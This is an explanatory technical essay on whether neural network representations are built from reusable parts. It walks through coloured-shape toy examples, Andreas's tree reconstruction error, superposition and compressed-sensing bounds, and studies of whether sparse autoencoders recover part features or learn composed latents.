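# Compositional structure in neural representations, and whether feature-finding methods can detect it

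## What it means for a representation to be built from parts

An artificial neural network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. The activations on an input are the network's representation of that input. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, try to explain these numbers in terms people can understand. Nobody could catalogue every possible input, so most of them look for reusable pieces. For example, the property "red" might produce the same pattern in the activations whether the object is a square or a circle. A system that builds complex representations out of simpler ones in this way is compositional, and cognitive scientists were already arguing in the 1980s over whether neural networks could be. The argument now is mostly about the sparse autoencoder, the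 usual tool for finding the pieces, which is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Some hold that it recovers the pieces, some that it tends to learn whole combinations, and some that any list of pieces leaves out how they fit together.

### Nine units or six

A simple example is a network that takes one coloured shape at a time as input. The colour is red, green or blue and the shape is a circle, a square or a triangle, so there are nine possible objects. The most direct code gives each object its own unit, or position in the list of activations, so a red square switches on only the red-square unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation and noted that it is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of what it represents. The alternative uses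 six units, three for the colours and three for the shapes, and a red square switches on the "red" and "square" units together.

Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Features in the six-unit code, such as "red", are parts because they can occur in many combinations. The nine-unit code has only composed features, such as "red square", each of which is a combination represented as a single item.

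The code of parts needs only three fewer units here, but the gap widens quickly. Adding three sizes raises the local code to 27 units and the code of parts to nine. With ten attributes of three values each, the local code needs 59,049 units and the code of parts needs 30. The codes also differ in how they handle combinations absent from training. If no green triangle appears in training, one can still activate the "green" and "triangle" units. Training has already adjusted those units' outgoing connections on green squares and red triangles. The local code's green-triangle unit has never been active, so training has not connected it to anything useful.

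However, the local code can distinguish some scenes that the six-unit code cannot. If a red circle and a blue square appear together, the local code switches on one unit for each object, so the scene is unambiguous. The six-unit code switches on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", just as it would for a blue circle and a red square.

### A definition and a measure

The general idea is that a representation is compositional if it equals a fixed rule applied to separately encoded parts. Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, write this as

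$$\psi(x) = C\big(\psi_1(a_1), \dots, \psi_n(a_n)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\psi(x)$ is its representation, and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the constituents of the input (red and square, say). Each $\psi_i$ turns one constituent into a vector without regard to the others, and $C$ is the composition rule, which is the same for every input. In the six-unit code, $C$ concatenates the three colour numbers and the three shape numbers, in that order. Another common choice is addition, in which all the part vectors have the same length and the representation is their sum. If $C$ and the $\psi_i$ are invertible, the constituents can be recovered from the representation.

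The definition is of little use unless it specifies which combination rules are allowed. For example, if red is the colour vector $(1,0,0)$, square is the shape vector $(0,1,0)$, and $C$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, the result is nine numbers, where one is 1 and the rest are 0. This is the local code, so even that code is compositional under a multiplicative rule, though not under addition or concatenation.

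Andreas (2019) proved in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* that if every input has its own distinct analysis into parts, some rule for combining the parts will always fit the representations perfectly, because the rule can be a lookup table. Measuring compositionality therefore requires choosing a restricted family of rules beforehand.

With a rule in hand, the measure that Andreas proposed is the distance between the actual representations and the best approximation that the rule allows. It assumes that the experimenter already knows the parts of each input. For an object with a colour and a shape, the procedure gives each of the six parts an unknown vector $\eta$, chooses all six so as to make the total error over the dataset as small as possible, and then reports

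$$\mathrm{TRE}(x) = \delta\big(\psi(x),\; \eta_{\text{colour}(x)} * \eta_{\text{shape}(x)}\big),$$

where $*$ is the chosen composition rule and $\delta$ is a distance that equals zero only for identical representations. The initials stand for tree reconstruction error, since in general the parts may be nested in a tree, with the rule applying at every branch. The score for a dataset is the average over its inputs.

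In the coloured-shapes example, with addition as the rule and squared Euclidean distance as the distance, the six-unit code scores 0 because the vector for a red square is exactly a "red" vector plus a "square" vector. For the nine-unit code, the best additive approximation to a red square puts 5/9 on the red-square unit, 2/9 on each of the four units that share its colour or its shape, and −1/9 on each of the remaining four. The error is 4/9, compared with a squared length of 1 for the vector itself, so addition captures some of this local code but not all of it.

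On real data, the measure agrees loosely with human judgment. Andreas trained word and phrase vectors on 250 million words of news text and compared the error for two-word compounds with human ratings of how far the words explain the meaning of the whole. The correlation was −0.34, so phrases rated more compositional tended to have lower error. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had among the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" among the highest. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies a variant of the measure to language models. This variant takes the vectors for the sub-phrases from the model itself and searches only for the rule that joins them. Some representations are easier to decompose than others whatever the parts, so *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides the error for the real attributes by the error for randomly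 assigned ones.

A representation with low error can still be a poor one. In another experiment, Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks in which one network sent the other a short code describing two objects. Codes with lower error had a smaller gap between performance on familiar and new objects (a correlation of 0.50 between error and gap), but they also tended to perform worse overall. Many of them were trivial, such as a code that sends the same message for all objects. Such a code fits a compositional rule perfectly but conveys nothing, which is why the requirement that the parts be recoverable matters.

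### Sums of directions, and more features than dimensions

Most current work assumes that the rule is addition. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i v_i.$$

The vector $h$ holds the $d$ activations at one place in the network, and $v_i$ is the unit vector giving the direction of feature $i$. The strength of that feature on this input is $f_i$, which is zero if the feature is absent, and $b$ is a constant offset. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There are similar findings for images. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives an example in which the representation of an elephant plus that of a pink ball approximates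 the representation of a picture containing both.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that representations decompose into features one can understand independently and the claim that those features are directions. The features may be very complicated functions of the input, since only the step from features to activations has to be linear. Directions are convenient for a network because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, which can pick out a direction in a single step. Elhage and colleagues also note that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. The nine-unit code is perfectly linear if the features are "red square", "blue circle" and so on, so the hypothesis can be true of a network whether or not it uses parts.

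If the directions are at right angles to each other, the inner product $\langle h - b, v_i\rangle$ (multiply matching entries and add up) gives back $f_i$ exactly. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions, but the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. A network that uses nearly orthogonal directions to represent more features than it has dimensions is in superposition. Each active feature then slightly disturbs the readings of the others, which is called interference.

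Elhage and colleagues showed superposition arising in a very small network. The network compresses a list of feature values $f$ to a shorter vector $h = Wf$ and is trained to reconstruct $f$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + c)$. The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, $c$ is a bias and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one case, $f$ had five features and $h$ had two dimensions. When all features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

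Superposition works only if features are rarely active together. If five features are arranged in a regular pentagon and one is active with strength 1, its two neighbours give a false reading of about 0.31 and the other two a reading of −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative bias can remove the small positive ones. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active with strength 1, their sum points in the direction of the feature between them. That feature then has a reading of 0.62, while the two active features have readings of only 0.19.

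### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition means that single neurons are poor guides to features, and that the directions have to come from somewhere else. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to learn them from the activations alone. In the form that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, made standard, it has two steps. The encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

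and the decoder computes

$$\hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

The input $h$ is an activation vector with $d$ entries, as before. The vector $z$ has $m$ entries, usually many more than $d$, and each entry is the value of one latent. $W_e$ is an $m \times d$ matrix of encoder weights, $W_d$ a $d \times m$ matrix of decoder weights, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are biases. The output $\hat h$ is the attempt to rebuild $h$. Since the decoder is linear, $\hat h$ is a sum of the columns of $W_d$, each weighted by its latent. These columns are the dictionary, and the hope is that they coincide with the directions $v_i$. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce, on average over a large number of activations,

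$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the number $\lambda$. The dictionary columns normally have length 1; otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every latent and lengthening its column to match.

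Without the penalty, the problem would have no unique solution, since 512 numbers can be written as a sum over several thousand directions in infinitely many ways. Recovery relies on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time, an idea from compressed sensing. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in the relevant layer, and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. They preferred the SAE to more powerful algorithms partly because a stronger method might extract features that the network itself cannot access.

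Neither term of the loss involves concepts or how the network uses its activations. A latent is therefore distinct from a feature and may not match one. Bricken and colleagues use "feature" for both, but *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) reserves "feature" for what the model operates on and "latent" for what the SAE has learned. The latents that are non-zero on a given input form its active set.

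### Composition and superposition compete for space

People have long used "distributed representation" for any code that spreads an object over several units. In an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that the phrase covers two different strategies, composition and superposition. He supports this with four codes for coloured shapes that Simon Thorpe published in 1989, judging each by what a linear readout can select from it. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the units followed by a threshold, which is about what one neuron in the next layer can compute. The table applies the four codes to the nine shapes, with units that are either on or off.

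| Thorpe's name | Units | How it represents a red square | What a linear readout can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 9 | one unit of its own | any set of objects whatever |
| Semi-local | 6 | "red" and "square" | any colour, shape or single object, but not every set |
| Semi-distributed | 4 | a pattern for red and a pattern for square | the same, as long as one object is present |
| High-distributed | 4 | an arbitrary pattern | few colours or shapes |

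A neuron reading from the local code can fire for red circles and blue triangles but not for red triangles or blue circles. No linear readout of the six-unit code can do this. The scores for a red circle and a blue triangle have the same total as the scores for a red triangle and a blue circle, because each pair uses the weights for red, blue, circle and triangle once. The first two scores therefore cannot both exceed a threshold that the other two fall below.

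The high-distributed code uses superposition but not composition. Four on-off units have sixteen states, enough to give every object its own, but the states for the three red objects need not have anything in common. The semi-distributed code represents colour and shape separately. For example, red can turn on unit A, blue unit B, and green both, with two more units encoding shape in the same way. A neuron can still detect red by computing A minus B. This method fails when a red object and a blue object appear together, because A and B are then both on, which is the pattern for green.

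Unit A in this code is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features, in this case red and green. Polysemanticity is an observation about a unit, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists others, including features that are orthogonal to each other but not aligned with the neurons.

The two strategies compete because a set of units has a limited number of states. If $n$ features can each be on or off independently, they form $2^n$ combinations. Since $m$ on-off units have $2^m$ states, they can hold at most $m$ fully composable features. If the features never combine, the same units can hold $2^m$ of them. Olah describes composition and superposition as two ways to use the same exponential volume.

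The strategies can share the space of possible patterns when composition is limited. The six colour and shape features could form 64 on-off patterns, but a single object can produce only nine. The semi-distributed code saves two units by not reserving room for the other 55. Real features are probably sparse in a similar way, and if so, we should expect networks to mix the strategies. The mixture is tolerable for interpretability as long as it preserves composition, because researchers can then study the parts one at a time instead of every combination.

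### Co-occurrence, implication and role

"Composition" can refer to several relations between parts, and a method may work for one and fail for another. In the simplest, the parts occur together without constraining each other. A red object may or may not be square, and a picture of an elephant may or may not include a ball. Addition represents this case well, and so does a bag of features, which lists the features present but not how they are related. Bolik and colleagues argue that, on this view, a shovel should not become less of a shovel because it is yellow, so the features active for "yellow shovel" should be close to the union of those active for "yellow" and "shovel".

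Parts are harder to separate when one implies another. Squares and triangles have corners, and circles do not, so "has corners" is a valid part. But "square" never appears without it. The activation for a square therefore always includes both directions in a fixed combination, and no example in the data shows how much of the activation belongs to each. Hierarchies like this (a poodle is a dog, a dog is an animal) are common in language, and *Tree SAE* (2026) is one of several proposals to learn them explicitly.

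Sometimes the parts also have an order or fill different roles. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) ask how a network might represent a duck perched on a capybara. The sum of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector is the same whichever animal is on top. Recording which item fills which role is called binding, and plain addition cannot do it. Andreas had the same problem with pairs of objects, since a green square with a blue triangle must differ from a green triangle with a blue square. He replaced $\theta + \theta'$ with $A\theta + B\theta'$, using a different matrix for each position. The rule is still fairly simple, but a list of the features present is no longer enough to describe the result.

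### What there is to detect

Suppose a network represents the nine shapes as sums of six directions, and someone trains an SAE on its activations. The SAE might learn one latent for each part, including one that fires on red things whatever their shape. Or it might learn nine latents, one for each combination, with directions proportional to sums such as $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}}$, and have no latent for "red" at all. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but theedition with nine latents needs only one active latent for each activation, while the other needs two. This is the reason for the worry that the sparsity penalty favours combinations.

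The nine-latent dictionary preserves the information about parts. If the network adds its parts, changing a blue square to a red square shifts the activation by the same vector as changing a blue circle to a red circle. A researcher could notice this by comparing what the latents contribute to the activation on each input. In a network with a true local code, the two shifts would differ. So a researcher can detect the rule that joins the parts without having a latent for any of them, but only by comparing latents rather than inspecting them one by one.

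It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and infer a part that isn't there. A common way to look for a known concept is to train a linear readout, or probe, to predict it from the activations. On the local code, a probe for "red" succeeds easily by adding up the three red units. Olah's view that this code still has no "red" feature seems right. A successful probe shows that the information is available to the next layer, but not whether the network represents red as a part.

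Finding the rule is harder for an SAE than finding either kind of feature, because its decoder adds up latents by construction, whatever the network does. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for interactions between latents to the decoder, on the grounds that a purely additive decoder cannot hold both the basic features and their non-linear combinations. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, point out that even where contributions add up exactly inside the activation, later layers can make their effects reinforce or suppress one another. The separate effects of two latents on the output are then not enough to predict their combined effect. Ma and colleagues test for this by removing different subsets of latents' contributions from an activation and measuring how the network's output changes, rather than by checking how well an SAE rebuilds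 its input.

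## The view that activations are sums of parts which sparse methods can recover

On the most optimistic view of sparse autoencoders, the formula $h \approx b + \sum_i f_i v_i$ is a literal description of a trained network's activations. The network would have a definite set of features, each with its own direction, and only a few would be active on any input. The features would include reusable parts such as "red" and "square". If this is right, finding the parts is a case of compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from far fewer measurements. Here the measurements are the $d$ activations, and the long list contains the strengths of the network's $n$ features.

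### How many dimensions a million features need

Suppose at most $k$ of the $n$ features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations follow the additive formula above. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature's strength to within a small error $\epsilon$.

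If only the first claim has to hold and the decoder can be any algorithm, classical results guarantee exact recovery from about

$$d \approx k \log(n/k)$$

dimensions, for well-chosen directions. One suitable algorithm is basis pursuit. Of all the lists of strengths that reproduce $h$, it picks the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which is the same total that the sparsity penalty in an SAE pushes down. If the decoder has to be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as

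$$d \approx \frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log(n/k),$$

and that a number of order $k^2 \log n$ is enough.

The square comes from interference. A linear readout $p_i$ for feature $i$ returns

$$\langle p_i, h\rangle = f_i\langle p_i, v_i\rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle p_i, v_j\rangle .$$

Up to $k$ unwanted terms can add up with the same sign, so each inner product has to stay below about $\epsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have inner products of around $1/\sqrt d$, so $d$ has to grow as $k^2$. A non-linear decoder can work with a smaller $d$ because it estimates the features jointly and can attribute a weak reading of one feature to the others that are active.

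Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, work out the case of a million features with 100 active. With natural logarithms and all constants set to one, the non-linear decoder needs about 920 dimensions and the linear one about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096, which is enough for the non-linear decoder but far too few for the linear one. The 20,000 is only an illustration, because the lower bound behind it holds when the permitted error exceeds $k^{3/2}\sqrt5/\sqrt n$. That is about 2.24 here, which is larger than the full range of the strengths, from −1 to 1.

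A rough calculation suggests that, even at this scale, a network can encode a feature linearly without making it linearly readable. Take a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions and let 100 features be active with strength 1. If we read each feature along its own direction, an inactive feature gives a false reading of around $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$. But with a million features, about 700 inactive ones will read above 0.5 by chance, compared with 100 active ones. A probe for any one feature would be right on almost every input, yet most of the features that read above 0.5 on a given input would be absent.

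An SAE relies on both claims because its decoder is additive and its encoder is nearly linear. Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to features that are either on or off, and conclude that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout does not greatly increase the number of features it can handle.

### Recovering the code and recovering the dictionary

The smaller count assumes that the decoder is already given the directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish finding the code (the list of strengths $f$ for one input) when the dictionary of directions is known from finding the dictionary itself.

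Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions $v_i$, and leave out the constant offset, so that $h = Vf$. The standard condition for recovering the code is the restricted isometry property. It requires that, for some $\delta$ below 1,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert f\rVert^2 \le \lVert Vf\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert f\rVert^2$$

for every $f$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of any sparse code. We need this for $s = 2k$ because the difference between two codes with $k$ active features can have up to $2k$ non-zero entries. If two different codes produced the same activation, $V$ would send their difference to zero, which the condition forbids.

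The five directions in a pentagon meet this condition for one active feature but not for two, which is why two active features there could produce the same activation as a third. A dictionary that contains "red", "square" and a composed "red square" direction proportional to their sum also fails, since it can represent the same activation with one latent or with two. Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability once $d$ is around $k\log(n/k)$. Checking a particular dictionary is impractical because the condition covers every set of $2k$ columns.

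When the dictionary is unknown, there is a further ambiguity. For any invertible matrix $M$, the product $Vf$ equals $(VM)(M^{-1}f)$, so a different dictionary with different codes fits equally well. Sparsity eliminates most of these alternatives because $M^{-1}f$ usually has many non-zero entries. To eliminate the rest, the data must be varied. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, express this through the active sets $S$ and $S'$ of two independent inputs. For every pair of different features $i$ and $j$, they require

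$$P(S \cap S' = \{i\}) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P(i \in S,\; j \in S',\; S \cap S' = \varnothing) > 0.$$

For each feature, some pair of inputs must have only that feature in common. For any two features, there must also be two inputs, one containing each feature, that have no features in common. Nelson and colleagues also require that the strengths of features active together vary independently enough to fill a region, rather than stay in a fixed ratio.

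The coloured shapes show why both kinds of variety matter. If the strengths of "red" and "square" vary separately, the activations for red squares spread out over a plane that contains both directions. The activations for red circles spread out over another plane, and the two planes meet in a line along the direction for "red". If the strengths never varied, each kind of object would be a single point, and the dictionary of nine composed latents would fit perfectly. With varying strengths, it no longer does, because a latent pointing along $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}}$ can reproduce strengths of 0.6 and 0.6, but not 0.9 and 0.3.

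### Why combinations should not pay

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn this into a general argument against composed latents. They assume that the network has an exact dictionary of $n$ features with at most $k$ active, that this dictionary keeps different sparse codes distinct, and that feature strengths vary freely within every set of $k$ features. They prove that no other well-behaved dictionary, however large, can reproduce all the activations with fewer than $k$ active latents. A dictionary with fewer than $n$ directions needs at least $2k$ active latents on some inputs. Adding latents for combinations therefore can't reduce the number of active latents the SAE needs in the worst case.

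These assumptions are very strong. No dataset contains every set of 100 features out of a million, and a real SAE has too few latents and reconstructs imperfectly. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result for an SAE with $m$ latents, $m < n$, whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers feature $i$ approximately whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j\,>\,m} p_j ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, the sum runs over all features rarer than the $m$ commonest, and $C$ is a constant. As the SAE grows, the sum shrinks and rarer features qualify. The guarantee is modest. If prevalence falls with the square of a feature's rank, it covers a number of features of order $\sqrt m$, or a few hundred for an SAE with 131,072 latents, although many more were recoverable in their simulations.

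Their informal example is a person with a limited vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save effort until the person had to describe a tree on its own, which would take "sidewalktree" and a second word meaning "no sidewalk". The argument for a separate word for "tree" works only if trees sometimes appear alone. The theorem therefore requires that, whenever one feature is active, any other has at least some fixed probability of being absent. Peng and colleagues accept that an SAE may merge heavily correlated features, and call the merged features molecules.

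### The first recovery experiments

Even if the right dictionary is unique, it does not follow that training an SAE will find it. The first evidence that it could came from a simple experiment, now mainly of historical interest, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of the AI company Conjecture (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They invented 512 features with random directions in 256 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of about five active features on average, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then trained SAEs on these sums and compared the dictionary columns $w_j$ with the true directions, using

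$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(v_i, w_j),$$

which equals 1 if every true direction has an exact match.

Recovery was nearly complete across a roughly tenfold range of sparsity penalty weights and with dictionaries that had up to eight times as many latents as features. The researchers had thought it plausible that an SAE would reconstruct well but learn the wrong directions. The post *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* independently reproduced the result.

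Sharkey and colleagues' experiment was a weak test of correlated features. They made some features more common than others and correlated their probabilities of being active, and the SAEs still recovered them. But they did not vary the amount of correlation, and they agreed with a commenter that, once those probabilities are fixed, the presence of one feature gives no information about another. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) later found that SAEs clearly fail in toy models when allowed too few latents per input, because mixing correlated features then gives a better reconstruction than the true directions do. Allowing too many latents can be just as harmful. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, cite an experiment with 128 known features in which recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent as the number of active latents rose from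 20 to 50.

Invented data of this kind satisfy the view's main assumption by construction. Sharkey and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes often had quite different latents when trained on a language model with 31 million parameters. They later suspected that they had not trained those SAEs for long enough. In *Minor sparse coding update* (early 2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge raised the number of invented features to eight per dimension and switched to a language model only 16 dimensions wide.

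### Whether trained SAEs meet the conditions

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Nelson and colleagues test a weaker property, whether an SAE is identifiable. An SAE is identifiable if two independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are correct, but if two runs disagree, they cannot both have found the network's features. Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee identifiability, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well while activating different latents.

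Their positive result replaces restricted isometry with a measurable condition that needs to hold only for the combined active sets of pairs of inputs that occur in the data. If it holds, and the data vary in the ways described above, two SAEs with low reconstruction error must nearly agree, and the remaining disagreement vanishes as the error goes to zero.

Nelson and colleagues started from the common TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero instead of penalising their sum. AbsTopK also allows negative strengths. Their own iSAE adds a training term that pushes the dictionary towards the isometry condition, and iSAE-ME replaces the one-step encoder with five repeated steps. They trained each SAE several times, both on sums of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The table gives the average cosine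 similarity between matched directions from different runs, and the overlap between the runs' active sets (the latents active in both runs as a share of those active in either).

| SAE | Directions, invented data | Active sets, invented data | Directions, Pythia | Active sets, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
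| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the synthetic data, the five-step encoder is almost perfectly stable. This fits the argument that a nearly linear encoder is too weak, as does the finding that a separate iterative solver recovered consistent codes from the AbsTopK dictionaries (an overlap of 0.914) when the dictionaries' own encoders did not. The low score for TopK is less informative because the synthetic features could have negative strengths, so a TopK SAE would have needed two latents for each feature and had only one.

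Nelson and colleagues conclude that the standard TopK SAE is not identifiable on the language model. Its reconstruction error was 0.166 for inputs of length 1, far from the limit in which the theorem guarantees agreement. Its departure from isometry was nearly twice that on the invented data (0.183 against 0.098). The five-step encoder had the lowest error on Pythia but the least stable active sets. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation difficulties, but it would also be expected if the activations were not sparse sums of a fixed set of directions. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

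Peng and colleagues report more encouraging results from two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Composed latents that only reflected co-occurrences in one collection should not recur in SAEs trained on others.

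However, Peng and colleagues counted two directions as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. If "red" and "square" are orthogonal, an equal mixture of them has a similarity of 0.707 with each, so a latent for "red square" could count as a match for one for "red". They also matched latents by the correlation between their activations, which should separate "red" from "red square" better as long as many red things are not square. By that measure, 60 and 66 per cent of the latents persisted in the two models. Other comparisons are less favourable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found only 30 per cent of latents in common between two runs on Llama 3 8B.

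### What the view predicts

On this view, an SAE trained on three colours and three shapes should learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, rather than nine, one for each combination. This assumes that each colour appears with several shapes, the strengths vary, and the permitted number of active latents is about right. The same six latents should also describe a green triangle that was missing from training. In a language model, a larger dictionary should add rarer features while keeping the common ones. "Red square" should get its own latent only if the network represents it as a feature or if the two parts hardly ever occur separately.

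The view also implies that when an SAE fails, the fault lies in its dictionary, its encoder, its sparsity setting or its data. This has some support, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues recovered held-out combinations almost perfectly when they supplied the true dictionary. But with so many possible faults to choose from, the view could be used to explain away almost any result. A better test would be whether an SAE still replaces parts with combinations after someone has checked that the data are varied and the number of active latents is right.

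## The view that sparsity makes a method learn whole combinations

The sparsity penalty is supposed to push an SAE towards the network's own features. Till (2024) argued in a forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, that it can also push the SAE away from them. If two parts often occur together, one latent for the pair can rebuild the activation with less total latent activity than two latents for the parts. Training then rewards a latent for "red square" even if the network represents a red square only by adding its features for "red" and "square".

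### What a combined latent saves

Suppose the directions for "red" and "square", $v_1$ and $v_2$, are orthogonal, and both parts are active with strength $a$. With one latent for each part, both latents take the value $a$, so the penalty is $\lambda$ times $2a$. A latent for the pair points along $v_1 + v_2$, but its dictionary column must have length 1, so

$$a v_1 + a v_2 = \sqrt2\,a \cdot \frac{v_1 + v_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

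The single latent takes the value $\sqrt2\,a$, or about $1.41a$. The reconstruction is exact either way, but the penalty is 29 per cent lower. If the penalty counts active latents instead of summing their values, it falls from 2 to 1. The reduction grows with the number of parts, since the summed penalty for $k$ orthogonal parts of equal strength is $ka$ with separate latents and $\sqrt k\,a$ with a single latent.

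For the coloured shapes with fixed strengths, the sparsity penalty per object is therefore $\sqrt2\,a$ with the nine composed latents and $2a$ with the six parts, so an SAE with room for nine latents has a lower loss if it learns the combinations.

Till was also worried that the SAE might leave out other features to make room for combinations. His example has three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE can have one latent for each feature, or it can use its third latent for the combination of 1 and 2 and ignore feature 3. Which option has the lower loss depends on how often the features occur and on $\lambda$. If all strengths are 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the combination has the lower loss once features 1 and 2 occur together about 16 times as often as feature 3. At $\lambda = 0.5$, two and a half times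 as often is enough.

The saving requires the latents for features 1 and 2 to switch off when the combined latent is on. One commenter doubted that an SAE's simple encoder could arrange this, and another gave a solution. If the strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$ are always 0 or 1, the three latents can be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(f_2 - f_1), \qquad \sqrt2\;\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1).$$

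Exactly one of them is active whenever either feature is present.

Till thought this could explain feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a general one as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues had found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, and a larger SAE had separate latents for "the" in different branches of mathematics. They suggested that the network's own features might be even more specific. Till's explanation was instead that the network might have one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and that the larger SAE has room for more combinations of them.

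He proposed an extra training term that penalises pairs of dictionary columns for pointing in similar directions, measured by their absolute cosine similarity. A commenter tried a version of this on a one-layer language model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents, but the commenter did not report whether the term removed any combinations.

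### Two colours and two shapes

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on a version of the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* with four features and two dimensions. Following Olah's example of coloured shapes, they split the features into two pairs, which we can think of as two colours (red and blue) and two shapes (circle and square). Every input had one colour and one shape, and the four combinations were equally common.

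Since red and blue never occur together, the network represented them with opposite directions. It also represented circle and square with opposite directions, at right angles to the colours. If red points right and circle points up, a red circle with strengths 0.9 and 0.3 is the point $(0.9, 0.3)$ and a blue circle with the same strengths is $(-0.9, 0.3)$. An SAE trained on these points finds the parts if its four latents point right, left, up and down, and the combinations if they point along the diagonals.

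In the first dataset, the colour and the shape always had equal strengths. Anders and colleagues trained five SAEs with the same settings, and most of the latents pointed away from the parts. Only one SAE had any latent for a part. Changing the learning rate or penalty weight did not solve the problem.

In the second dataset, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. Anders and colleagues were surprised that the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. With a high learning rate and a weak penalty, some runs found parts, but other runs with the same settings found combinations and had a lower loss.

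They also tried two versions of Till's remedy. The first penalised the average cosine similarity between latents. It changed nothing, because the four diagonals are a rotation of the four parts and so are equally spread out. The second used absolute values, as Till had suggested, and sometimes made things worse by leaving two latents pointing in the same direction. Each of these two has absolute similarities to the other three latents that add up to 1, because it matches one and is at right angles to the other two. Turning it by 45 degrees would raise the sum to 2.12, so the penalty holds it in place.

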